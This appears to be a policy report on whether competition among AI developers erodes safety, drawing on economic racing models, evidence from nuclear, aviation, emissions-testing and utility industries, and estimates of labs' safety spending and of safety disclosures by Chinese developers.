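Economic models differ on how much a developer can achieve by slowing down alone. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's results are less encouraging. When one of the three labs in his model slows almost completely, to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Applying the same limit to all three labs would lower it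 to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves 27% of that reduction.

In Gan's model, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may not slow down at all. Each rival now has a better chance of winning, which has two effects. The contest between them is closer to even, so a month's lead changes the odds more and gives them more reason to speed up. But each also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them reason to slow down. The second effect is stronger only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a lab's basic value, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs that is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times the basic value, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times the basic value, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed. With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up.

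The two papers agree that restraint is more reliable when it binds every developer. They differ on how much one firm can influence the others. Gan's formula suggests that one firm's restraint is more likely to spread in a market of two or three developers than in a market of nine.

Timing and trust also matter, but neither paper accounts for them in much detail. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In its model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but not while the other continues.

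If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If detection is slow, each firm would rather stop second, and the race can continue until there is a disaster. Doubt about the rival's judgment has a similar effect. If both firms think the other will probably never stop, neither stops. Faster detection mostly helps, but it can also make it more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped.

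So the theory supports unilateral restraint mainly when rivals can see it quickly and believe it, and they can do neither when a lab quietly trains its next model more slowly.

There is a little evidence from human behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which unsafe development was faster. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done in the previous round, which gives some support to the idea that restraint can spread. But players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, so a company that slows down while it leads may get the least cooperation from the rivals chasing it. The players had no shareholders or regulators, so the experiment is better evidence that falling behind tempts people to be unsafe than of how strong that temptation would be in a real company.

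### The assumptions that decide the sign

Most of these disagreements come from different assumptions about the technology and the market rather than from economic logic. Outsiders could check some of these assumptions. They can roughly estimate the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, and they can read the law on who pays for an accident. Developers probably have better data than anyone else on the technical question of how much harder safety becomes as AI systems improve.

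| Assumption | Competition reduces safety when | The effect weakens or reverses when | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | The runner-up is close | The leader is far ahead | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as restated by Bova and colleagues |
| Reward for a small lead | A slight lead brings most of the prize | Customers switch easily, or luck plays a large part | Emery and colleagues; Gan; Choi and colleagues |
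| What happens to resources as firms multiply | More firms divide one fixed pool | Each firm brings its own resources; firms may then race less hard, though total risk can still rise | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan |
| How firms learn about danger | Their own tests reveal most of it, and being first pays well | A rival's release reveals more, so each firm prefers to wait | Choi and colleagues |
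| Who bears the harm | Outsiders do, or all firms share it | The firm's own customers notice it and can leave | Gan; Tsoy |
| Effect of performance on safety, when computing power gets cheaper | Better systems are much harder to make safe | Better systems are about as easy to make safe, or easier | Jensen and colleagues |
| Whether firms can see each other slow down | They find out late or not at all | They find out quickly and trust what they see | Fudenberg and Koh, in both papers |

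## What competition and state ownership did to safety in older industries

Unlike AI, older industries have long accident records and enough facilities under different owners to compare. Economists have used these to study how safety changes when a plant moves from a regulated monopoly into an open market, or when a government runs it instead of a company. The results vary considerably between industries and, as in the economic models, depend heavily on who bears the losses from a failure.

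### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

From the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets. Until then, utilities had run the nuclear plants and could charge customers enough to cover their costs. The utilities then sold about half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety.

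Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at the reactors that utilities kept, which removes any trend that affected the whole country. If anything, the sold reactors did better. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation, and the plants produced more electricity over the same period.

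Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe event can shut down a plant and stop its revenue. A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that makes $20 on each megawatt-hour would lose 720,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day shutdown, or $14.4 million before any repairs. An independent owner bears all of that loss, while a utility that can recover its costs from customers bears much less.

The result is uncertain, partly because unsafe events are rare, which makes the estimates noisy. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors of method and data in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. That effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side seems to have found the decline in safety that critics of deregulation had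 feared, but whether safety improved is still in dispute.

The sales also concentrated ownership. Most nuclear companies used to own only one or two reactors, but by the time Davis and Wolfram wrote *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, the three largest controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. Better safety could therefore have come from companies learning across a larger fleet, not from competition. Reactor owners also don't race one another. A plant that closes for a month of maintenance loses a month of sales but can sell all its power again when it reopens, whereas an AI developer that waits a month may lose customers to a competitor.

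### Emissions tests, where customers want leniency

New York State licenses private garages to carry out its mandatory car emissions tests. The state fixes the price, so garages can't undercut each other, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

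Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of an emissions testing station raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, with the car's age, mileage and model held constant. About 700 of every 10,000 cars normally fail, and one more rival turns roughly nine of those failures into passes. The first rival has about three times this average effect. The effect is small, but the extra passes go to dirty cars, and the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions.

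Busy areas might have healthier cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where the pattern should disappear if competition was the cause. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals didn't make them more lenient. Cars built before 2001 are easier to pass dishonestly, because they can pass with two self-check indicators not ready, while newer cars are allowed only one. The effect of competition was about 0.25 points for the older cars and close to zero for the newer ones. New garages, which need customers most, reacted to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and Bennett and colleagues don't call the link definitely causal, but any other explanation would have to account for all of these patterns.

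The garages were breaking the law, so having a rule was not enough. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits and, based on these and on complaints, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year, and many garages evidently worried more about losing customers than about being penalised.

Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. Researchers who compared carmakers' emissions on the road with the legal standards found more cheating where competition was fiercer, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. They measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers.

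AI resembles these cases in two ways. Some customers will prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, and a dangerous answer will usually harm someone other than the customer. Also, a developer that chooses and pays its own outside evaluator is in much the same position as a driver choosing a garage to inspect their car.

### Airlines with thin profits

Competition can also affect safety indirectly, by leaving companies with less money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether profits at 35 large American airlines predicted their accidents the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. The one-year gap matters because an accident itself costs money. The analysis also allowed for flight length, foreign routes, Alaskan weather and the general improvement in aircraft.

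An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, had about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 at the rates of the early 1980s. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so good managers producing both profits and safety doesn't fully explain it. Less serious incidents, which are more common, gave clearer results. At the smaller airlines in the sample, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest, higher profits went with slightly more reports, perhaps because safety inspectors watch those airlines more closely and leave them less room to cut back on safety.

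Rose measured profit, which can change independently of competition. The government stopped controlling American air fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to much more competition, yet the data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. Accidents are also too rare for the study to establish with certainty that small airlines differ from large ones in this respect.

Later evidence complicates the link between profit and safety. Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% by which performance was above or below the profit goal. A plausible reason is that managers are most tempted to make small savings on safety when they are just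 short of a target. If so, an AI developer that needs one more good quarter before raising money may be more likely to cut safety spending than one that is clearly failing.

### When the government is the operator

A government that owns a power plant should, in principle, care about the people who live near it. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) tested a similar idea by comparing how often public and private facilities in the United States break the same environmental laws. The data cover about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

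Public facilities did worse on every measure. A summary by the same two researchers, Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, gives the size of the differences:

| Measure | Public compared with similar private facilities |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
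| Clean-air violators that regulators fined | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities' monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Water violators that faced formal enforcement | 3% less likely |

These percentages are relative, and some of the absolute differences are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking some clean-air rule in a given year, so "9% more likely" means about one percentage point. The largest gap is in monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples on time or report the results. This gap is also the best evidence of a difference in management, because missed samples are usually management failures, whereas contamination can be bad luck. For AI, the nearest equivalents are testing a model and publishing the results.

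Konisky and Teodoro give two reasons for the difference. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public agency has to persuade politicians to raise the money. Regulators also find it hard to punish another part of government. The public ends up paying any fine on a public utility, and no regulator can close a city's only waterworks.

Suppose a plant can save $1 million by skipping a repair and risks a $5 million fine. If regulators fine private violators 22% of the time, the expected fine is $1.1 million and a private owner makes the repair. If public violators are 20% less likely to be fined, their risk is 17.6%, the expected fine is $880,000 and skipping the repair pays. (Only the 20% comes from the study.)

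A public agency may also be able to get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, lost a series of court and administrative battles over its Tellico Dam, which conflicted with environmental law. It then obtained an exemption from Congress.

The study's main weakness is that hardly any facilities changed owner. Public hospitals and utilities may take on harder work because nobody else will, and controls for local poverty and income only partly account for this. American town utilities also differ greatly from a state-directed AI champion. A government that wants to lead the world in AI will probably find the money for compliance, so the budget problem is less likely to apply. The enforcement problem is more likely to apply, and may be worse, because a government has more to lose by stopping its AI champion than by fining a water utility.

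### Political connections and coal mines in China

State influence can weaken regulation even without state ownership. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared workplace deaths at publicly listed Chinese companies with and without political connections. A company counted as connected if one of its top executives had held a senior government post. Between 2008 and 2013, connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about five deaths over the six years instead of one or two.

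Dangerous industries may hire more former officials, which would exaggerate the difference. With statistical controls, the death rate at connected companies was still two to three times as high as at unconnected ones, and the pattern also held within individual companies over time. When no workers had died, connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations. After fatal accidents, their share prices fell and their well-connected executives tended to leave. Fisman and Wang take this as suggestive evidence that connections help a company avoid safety measures beforehand rather than escape punishment later. The pattern within companies could still arise because they hire former officials when they plan riskier work, and political connections are also different from state ownership.

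Fisman and Wang found that the link was weaker in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion. This gives some reason to think that a state can regulate companies close to it if the individual officials gain from doing so. In AI, this would mean that the people who judge a national champion's model should not depend on the ministry that wants it released for their careers.

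In the 1990s and 2000s, several times as many miners died per tonne of coal in China's small township and village mines as in its large state-owned mines. This doesn't show that state ownership itself protects workers, because local governments owned many of the township mines, and the small mines also had less machinery and less-trained workers. The comparison does suggest that size and capital matter for safety, much as they seem to among airlines. It is also another example of a regulator with a stake in the business, since local governments often profited from the mines they were supposed to supervise.

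### Why drug companies don't compete safety away

Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they don't generally skip their trials. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures. The paper doesn't test this. Regulators won't let a company sell a drug without evidence from trials, injured patients can sue, and doctors can stop prescribing. These pressures keep safety above a minimum level even when companies race.

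In the first section's example, a developer left out a safeguard partly because the delay would have lost it $20 million of business to rivals. If a regulator makes every rival run the same tests, most of that loss disappears, and the developer gains more from the safeguard than it spends. Liability instead raises the developer's gain from the safeguard. The developer was bearing 15% of a $200 million harm, and if courts made it bear more than 20%, it would adopt the safeguard even with the full cost of delay.

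This account fits the other industries fairly well. The nuclear plants faced strong competition in selling power, but their regulator could shut them down. Hausman warns that the result might not hold with weaker safety rules, or at a plant so near closure that its owner has no future profits to protect. New York had a rule for its garages too, but it caught few offenders, and the harm fell on people who weren't customers. The public utilities had to follow the same rules as private ones, but the regulator was less willing to enforce them against the public ones.

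The cases conflict mostly on how ownership and money affect safety. Independent ownership did no visible harm to safety at nuclear plants, and private facilities obeyed environmental law more often than public ones. But private garages cheated when they had rivals, and the smaller airlines had more accidents after financially bad years. On this evidence, a private owner is safer than a public one only where somebody can penalize the owner for creating danger.

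Even a strong regulator inspects unevenly. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the US nuclear plants farthest from regional offices disproportionately get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raises the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but it comes from an industry with decades of inspection experience, which AI regulators lack.

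### How far the comparison holds for AI

The worst AI harms may be too rare to show up in any record. Rose had nearly a thousand airline accidents to analyse. Suppose developers release 100 models under one industrial structure, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 100 under another, where the chance is twice as high. There is a 74% chance that neither group causes a catastrophe, in which case their records would look equally good. Hausman's study also can't measure the risk of a disaster directly. It relies on smaller events and assumes that they rise and fall with that risk.

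AI also has no agreed equivalent of initiating events, which are defined the same way at every reactor. Developers choose many of their own tests, and a model that refuses dangerous requests more often than a rival in one company's test may do worse than that rival in another's. Without a common measure, a regulator can't easily set a minimum safety standard, and customers can't reward the safer company. Askell and colleagues add that developers may not know how dangerous a system is, in which case even a company that expects to pay for failures may spend too little on safety.

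Liability is weaker for AI too, especially for the largest harms. Even when somebody can trace a harm to one model, a company can't pay out more than it owns. DeepSeek, valued at about $92 billion in November 2026, could cover at most 9% of a $1 trillion disaster. Splitting a market among more developers can weaken liability further, even if the law stays the same. One developer worth $900 billion could pay for most of such a disaster, but if nine developers worth $100 billion each shared the market, whichever one caused it could pay for only a tenth.

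Nuclear power has the same problem, because a severe accident could cost far more than operators would have to pay. According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), the Price-Anderson Act required American plants to maintain about $660 million of cover in the 1980s. The Act also limits what operators owe beyond the required cover. The industry therefore relies on inspectors and the power to close a plant, which is probably a better model for AI than lawsuits are. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, noted that little regulation targeted AI in 2019. The European Union and California have since passed laws that cover frontier developers, but unlike drug regulation, neither requires approval before release. China requires a regulator to clear public chatbots, which is closer in form to drug approval, but the effect on safety depends on what the regulator checks.

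The comparison works better for some kinds of safety spending than for others. Competition may do little harm to spending that prevents failures in which the developer itself loses money, as a reactor's owner does in a shutdown, and could even help it. Competition should do the most harm to safeguards that slow a release or annoy customers and mainly protect other people. A developer's total safety budget could therefore stay the same or grow while competition cuts the spending that outsiders most need.

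## How to estimate what developers spend on safety

No accounting standard defines safety spending, and no frontier developer publishes a total. An analyst can still set rough bounds by measuring money, staff, computing power, and the time a developer spends testing a model before release. Each measure is incomplete, and a company that wants to look careful can inflate any of them.

### Product work or safety work

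A lot of work improves both the product and its safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to customers and more likely to stop when told to. A company could honestly record the cost as product development or as safety. The same goes for reducing false answers or preventing a malicious web page from taking control of an AI agent.

A narrow definition of safety spending counts only work that a developer would not pay for if it cared only about its customers. Such a developer would still teach its model to follow instructions, but it would have little reason to check whether the model could help a novice grow a pathogen. Competition is most likely to cut the spending that this definition covers. A broader definition includes anything that reduces harm, whatever the motive. Motives are usually mixed, so it is best to calculate both totals.

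Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They wanted a definition that regulators could use to limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Such a limit would give companies a reason to relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. That makes sense for a limit, but a safety total calculated this way would probably be too low.

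### What the accounts show

Anthropic's October 2026 filing gives a total for computing but doesn't divide it by purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. The company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and plans it as a whole, not by type of work. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares has some reason to play this down, so the lack of a safety figure doesn't mean the spending is small.

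Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The research group Epoch AI sorted their spending into categories and used press reports to do the same for Anthropic, but it had no separate category for safety.

| 2025 spending, $ million | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (first nine months) | Z.ai (first half) |
|---|---|---|---|
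| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included above) | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Z.ai's safety spending could be in any of these rows. Safety researchers' pay would come under staff, safety tests under research computing, and a filter on its live chatbot under computing to serve users. Even a complete safety budget would leave out the sales a company loses by delaying a model for safety reasons. A company could also inflate its safety budget by including ordinary cybersecurity or the lawyers who handle complaints.

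### Counting people

Estimates of how many people work on safety come mostly from former employees and depend on which teams are counted. In August 2024 *Fortune* reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16. His count left out people who dealt with everyday misuse. A company can raise its count by renaming a team or by including every engineer who occasionally runs a safety test.

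A less direct method is to look at what researchers publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and estimated the share about safety. The OpenAI and Anthropic titles came from company blogs, where each company chooses what to feature. The DeepMind titles came from an index of papers, so the essay treats DeepMind's share as a better guide to how its researchers spend their time. None of the shares covers work that the companies keep private.

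Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI does more of the work. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. The exact share is uncertain because Claude did the grading. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checks, and only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A small safety team may therefore do far more now than a team of the same size could in 2024.

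### Computing power

Computing power is currently the most useful of the four measures because Anthropic has published the share it uses for safety. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. The share was about 12% for the part of that research and development that AI carried out.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the separate computing power that runs safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous uses). Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so 6% of the computing could represent much more than 6% of the effort. However, the figure covers a single week and relies on what Gan calls "best-effort labels".

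*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose this measure partly because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can check how many chips a company runs more easily than what each experiment is for. A developer could still inflate its safety share by choosing a favourable week, labelling a capability experiment as safety, or running safety experiments on more chips than they need.

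Outside checks would help with these estimates. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these numbers themselves.

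In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known pledge of computing power for safety, promising to devote 20% of what it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team for this under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

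Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of compute would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to the compute the company had already secured in 2023. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose it started with 100 units of capacity, tripled that every year, and set aside 20 units for safety each year. Over four years, safety would have received 80 of 4,000 units (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700), or 2%. In the last year its share would have been 0.7%. Anyone reading a pledge like this should check whether the percentage applies to a fixed amount or to whatever the company has each year.

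### Time before release

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer more than all the computing power it uses for safety research. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, an average of $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a new model by a month lost the company 5% of that month's revenue (an invented figure), the delay would cost $280 million.

Outsiders rarely know when a model was ready, so they can't easily measure how long a developer waited. The length of the wait is also a poor measure of testing, because developers test models during training, and a company that runs its tests with AI agents may do more checking in a week than another does in a month. In its filing, Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pacing inside a company as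 a series of decisions that put safety before speed when the two conflict. Only some delays fit that description. A company that is short of chips or still fixing ordinary bugs can also say it is waiting for safety reasons.

### A low and a high estimate for one company

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what its safety computing cost in the second quarter of 2026. The low estimate counts only work the company labels as safety research. According to Epoch AI's figures, research and development accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025. If that share held in 2026, computing for research and development cost $3.34 billion in the quarter, and the 6% labeled as safety research cost $200 million.

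The high estimate starts with a larger research budget. Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of computing spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% includes spending on free users and the company's own everyday use, but the high estimate counts all of it as research. It then adds 4% of all computing for safety classifiers, a figure taken from an illustrative disclosure by Larsen and Dean. Finally, it assumes a tenth of the remaining research improved safety as well as capability.

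| What counts as safety | Cost in the quarter | Share of all computing spending |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safety research, with research at 60% of computing | $200 million | 3.6% |
| Labelled safety research, with research at 73% | $240 million | 4.4% |
| The $240 million plus classifiers | $470 million | 8.4% |
| All of that plus a tenth of other research | $850 million | 15.2% |

The high estimate is more than four times the low one, and most of the difference comes from the definition of safety spending. Neither estimate is a strict limit. The classifier share and the tenth of other research are assumptions, the 6% comes from a week just after the quarter ended, and the table leaves out salaries and delay. If a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 staff and other costs went to safety, that would add about $70 million a quarter.

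The definition can also change how developers rank. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, as Epoch AI reported. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's low estimate comes to $800 million a year, which OpenAI could match with 1.6% of its computing budget. Suppose OpenAI spent 2% on safety research and, because it has so many chatbot users to monitor, another 8% on classifiers. It would then spend more than Anthropic on safety research in dollars but less as a share of computing. Once classifiers count, OpenAI would also have the higher share, 10% against 8.4%. (OpenAI hasn't published either percentage.)

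Comparing Anthropic's safety spending in dollars with that of the Chinese companies mostly measures company size. If Anthropic's percentages were the same in the second quarter of 2025, its safety research used about $50 million of computing power. MiniMax's entire computing budget for research averaged $47 million a quarter that year. Z.ai would have had to spend more than half of its research computing budget on safety to reach $50 million. The share of research each company devotes to safety would be more useful for studying the effect of competition, but neither MiniMax nor Z.ai has published it.

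### Public money

There is no usable figure for what state-directed champions or public-private hybrids spend on safety, on any of the four measures. Shanghai AI Laboratory and TII in Abu Dhabi haven't published safety budgets that would allow an estimate, and there is no public breakdown of how much of the computing power in Korea's national project goes to safety. The only published share for the private market covers one company for one week, so spending data can't yet show whether any structure invests more than another.

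Several governments fund safety institutes. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and Canada announced C$50 million in 2024 for its own institute. These budgets aren't a substitute for the missing figures. At a state laboratory, public money pays for the developer's own safety work, but the British institute tests models made by private companies, so its budget doesn't show how a government spends money on a model it owns.

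How much a public institute's spending adds to total safety spending depends on how companies respond. If an institute spends $10 million on tests and a company then cuts $4 million from its own testing, total spending rises by only $6 million. Public testing could also lead a company to spend more, because its engineers have to give the testers access and fix the problems they find. Finding out which effect is larger would require company testing budgets from before and after an institute began work, and developers don't publish those.

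### How much society should spend

Economists' estimates of the right amount to spend on safety are far above what developers appear to spend. Charles Jones estimated in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk, as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes. He compared the risk with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion. The high estimate of Anthropic's safety spending is $3.4 billion a year, and ten developers spending that much would reach about a ninth of Jones's figure.

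*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an even larger number. In its model, a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate existential risk, even if the risk is at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. Safety research only reduces the risk, by an unknown amount, so the 10% is better read as a measure of how much is at stake than as a budget.

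A large shortfall doesn't show that competition is to blame, because a monopolist that bears little of the harm would also spend too little.

A target based on company budgets is easier to compare with what developers do. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that target, although it counts only computing power and covers a narrower range of work.

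Gan estimates how much extra safety computing might reduce the risk of catastrophe in the scenario used for his racing model. Raising safety's share of computing from the assumed 5% to about 15%, with the entire increase taken from computing that serves customers, cuts the estimated risk from 75% to 58%. Raising the share to about 31% cuts the risk to 41%.

The risk also depends on when a lab does its safety work. A lab can put more than a third of its computing power into safety at the start and gradually reduce the share to 5%, with the same loss of service to customers as in the 15% case. The risk then falls to 51%, because knowledge gained early makes every later stage safer. These percentages are illustrative, like the racing model's results.

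In Gan's model, where a lab should get extra computing power for safety work depends partly on the share it already uses for capability research. If that share is above about 64%, the lab should take some of the extra from capability research rather than all of it from customers. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was capability research, the model implies that Anthropic should move some computing power from capability research to safety. This would slow its own progress, which is the hardest thing for a company with close rivals to do alone.

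## How much developers publish about the safety of their models

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, but they do publish safety documents, which outsiders can count. These counts cover far more companies than the spending figures do, and they can also show whether a test result came out before a model's release or months afterwards.

### What a developer can disclose

In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests run on that model and their results. Developers also publish test results separately, in technical papers or blog posts, and some report incidents, such as criminals misusing a model. A framework can cover models that don't exist yet, so it mainly shows what a developer intends to do. A test result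 for a particular model is stronger evidence of safety work, because it requires someone to have tested the model.

Published results are still weak evidence of how much testing a company did. A company that publishes five test results may have run five tests or fifty. Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's system cards carry excerpts from outside evaluators' reports, but OpenAI makes the final decision on what to include, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

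Some safety results are also good advertising. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. People who defend computer systems can use these scores as a warning, but customers can also see them as evidence that the model is good with code, so an analyst has to decide whether to count them as safety disclosure.

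Other disclosures never become public. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require generative AI providers to inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). A company could report every incident to its regulator and still appear to disclose nothing if only public documents are counted.

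### The count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published the largest count so far. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by the nine Chinese developers listed in the first section. The figures below come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' report on the study, except for the last row, which is calculated by subtraction.

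| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of those 31, a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 releases in the last row presumably came with some safety information, such as a general description of safety training, but no result for the specific model.

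For 22 of the 31 models, the result appeared only after launch. A company can still respond to a late result by fixing a chatbot on its own servers, but it can't fix copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

The total averages about 95 releases per company, or one every three weeks for more than five years, even though several of the nine companies didn't exist for the whole period. No company builds a new flagship model that often, so the count almost certainly includes many of the small variants that open-weight developers release, such as the same model in several sizes or a version tuned for coding.

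Counting variants as separate releases can make a developer look less open than it is. A company that releases a model in eight sizes, with two versions of each, and publishes safety results only for the largest version has disclosed results for 1 release in 16, or 6%. A company that sells one large and one small model and publishes results only for the large one scores 50%. As a made-up example, if only one in eight of the 857 releases was a main model, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different main model, the share with published results would rise from 3.6% to 29%. Even then, most main models would have no published result. The variants also matter for safety, because a small model that anyone can download may lack the safeguards of the large one.

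The headline figures also combine nine companies and almost six years, so they don't show whether start-ups such as Moonshot publish more often than large technology groups such as Tencent, or whether publication has become more common since 2021, when few developers anywhere published system cards. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so the 3.6% doesn't show how China compares with the United States or Europe.

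Low disclosure also occurs outside China. The AI Agent Index examined 30 leading AI agents, built mainly in the United States and China, and found that developers had published a system card for the agent itself in only four cases, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Many agents run on models that have their own cards, so this figure isn't comparable with the Chinese one either.

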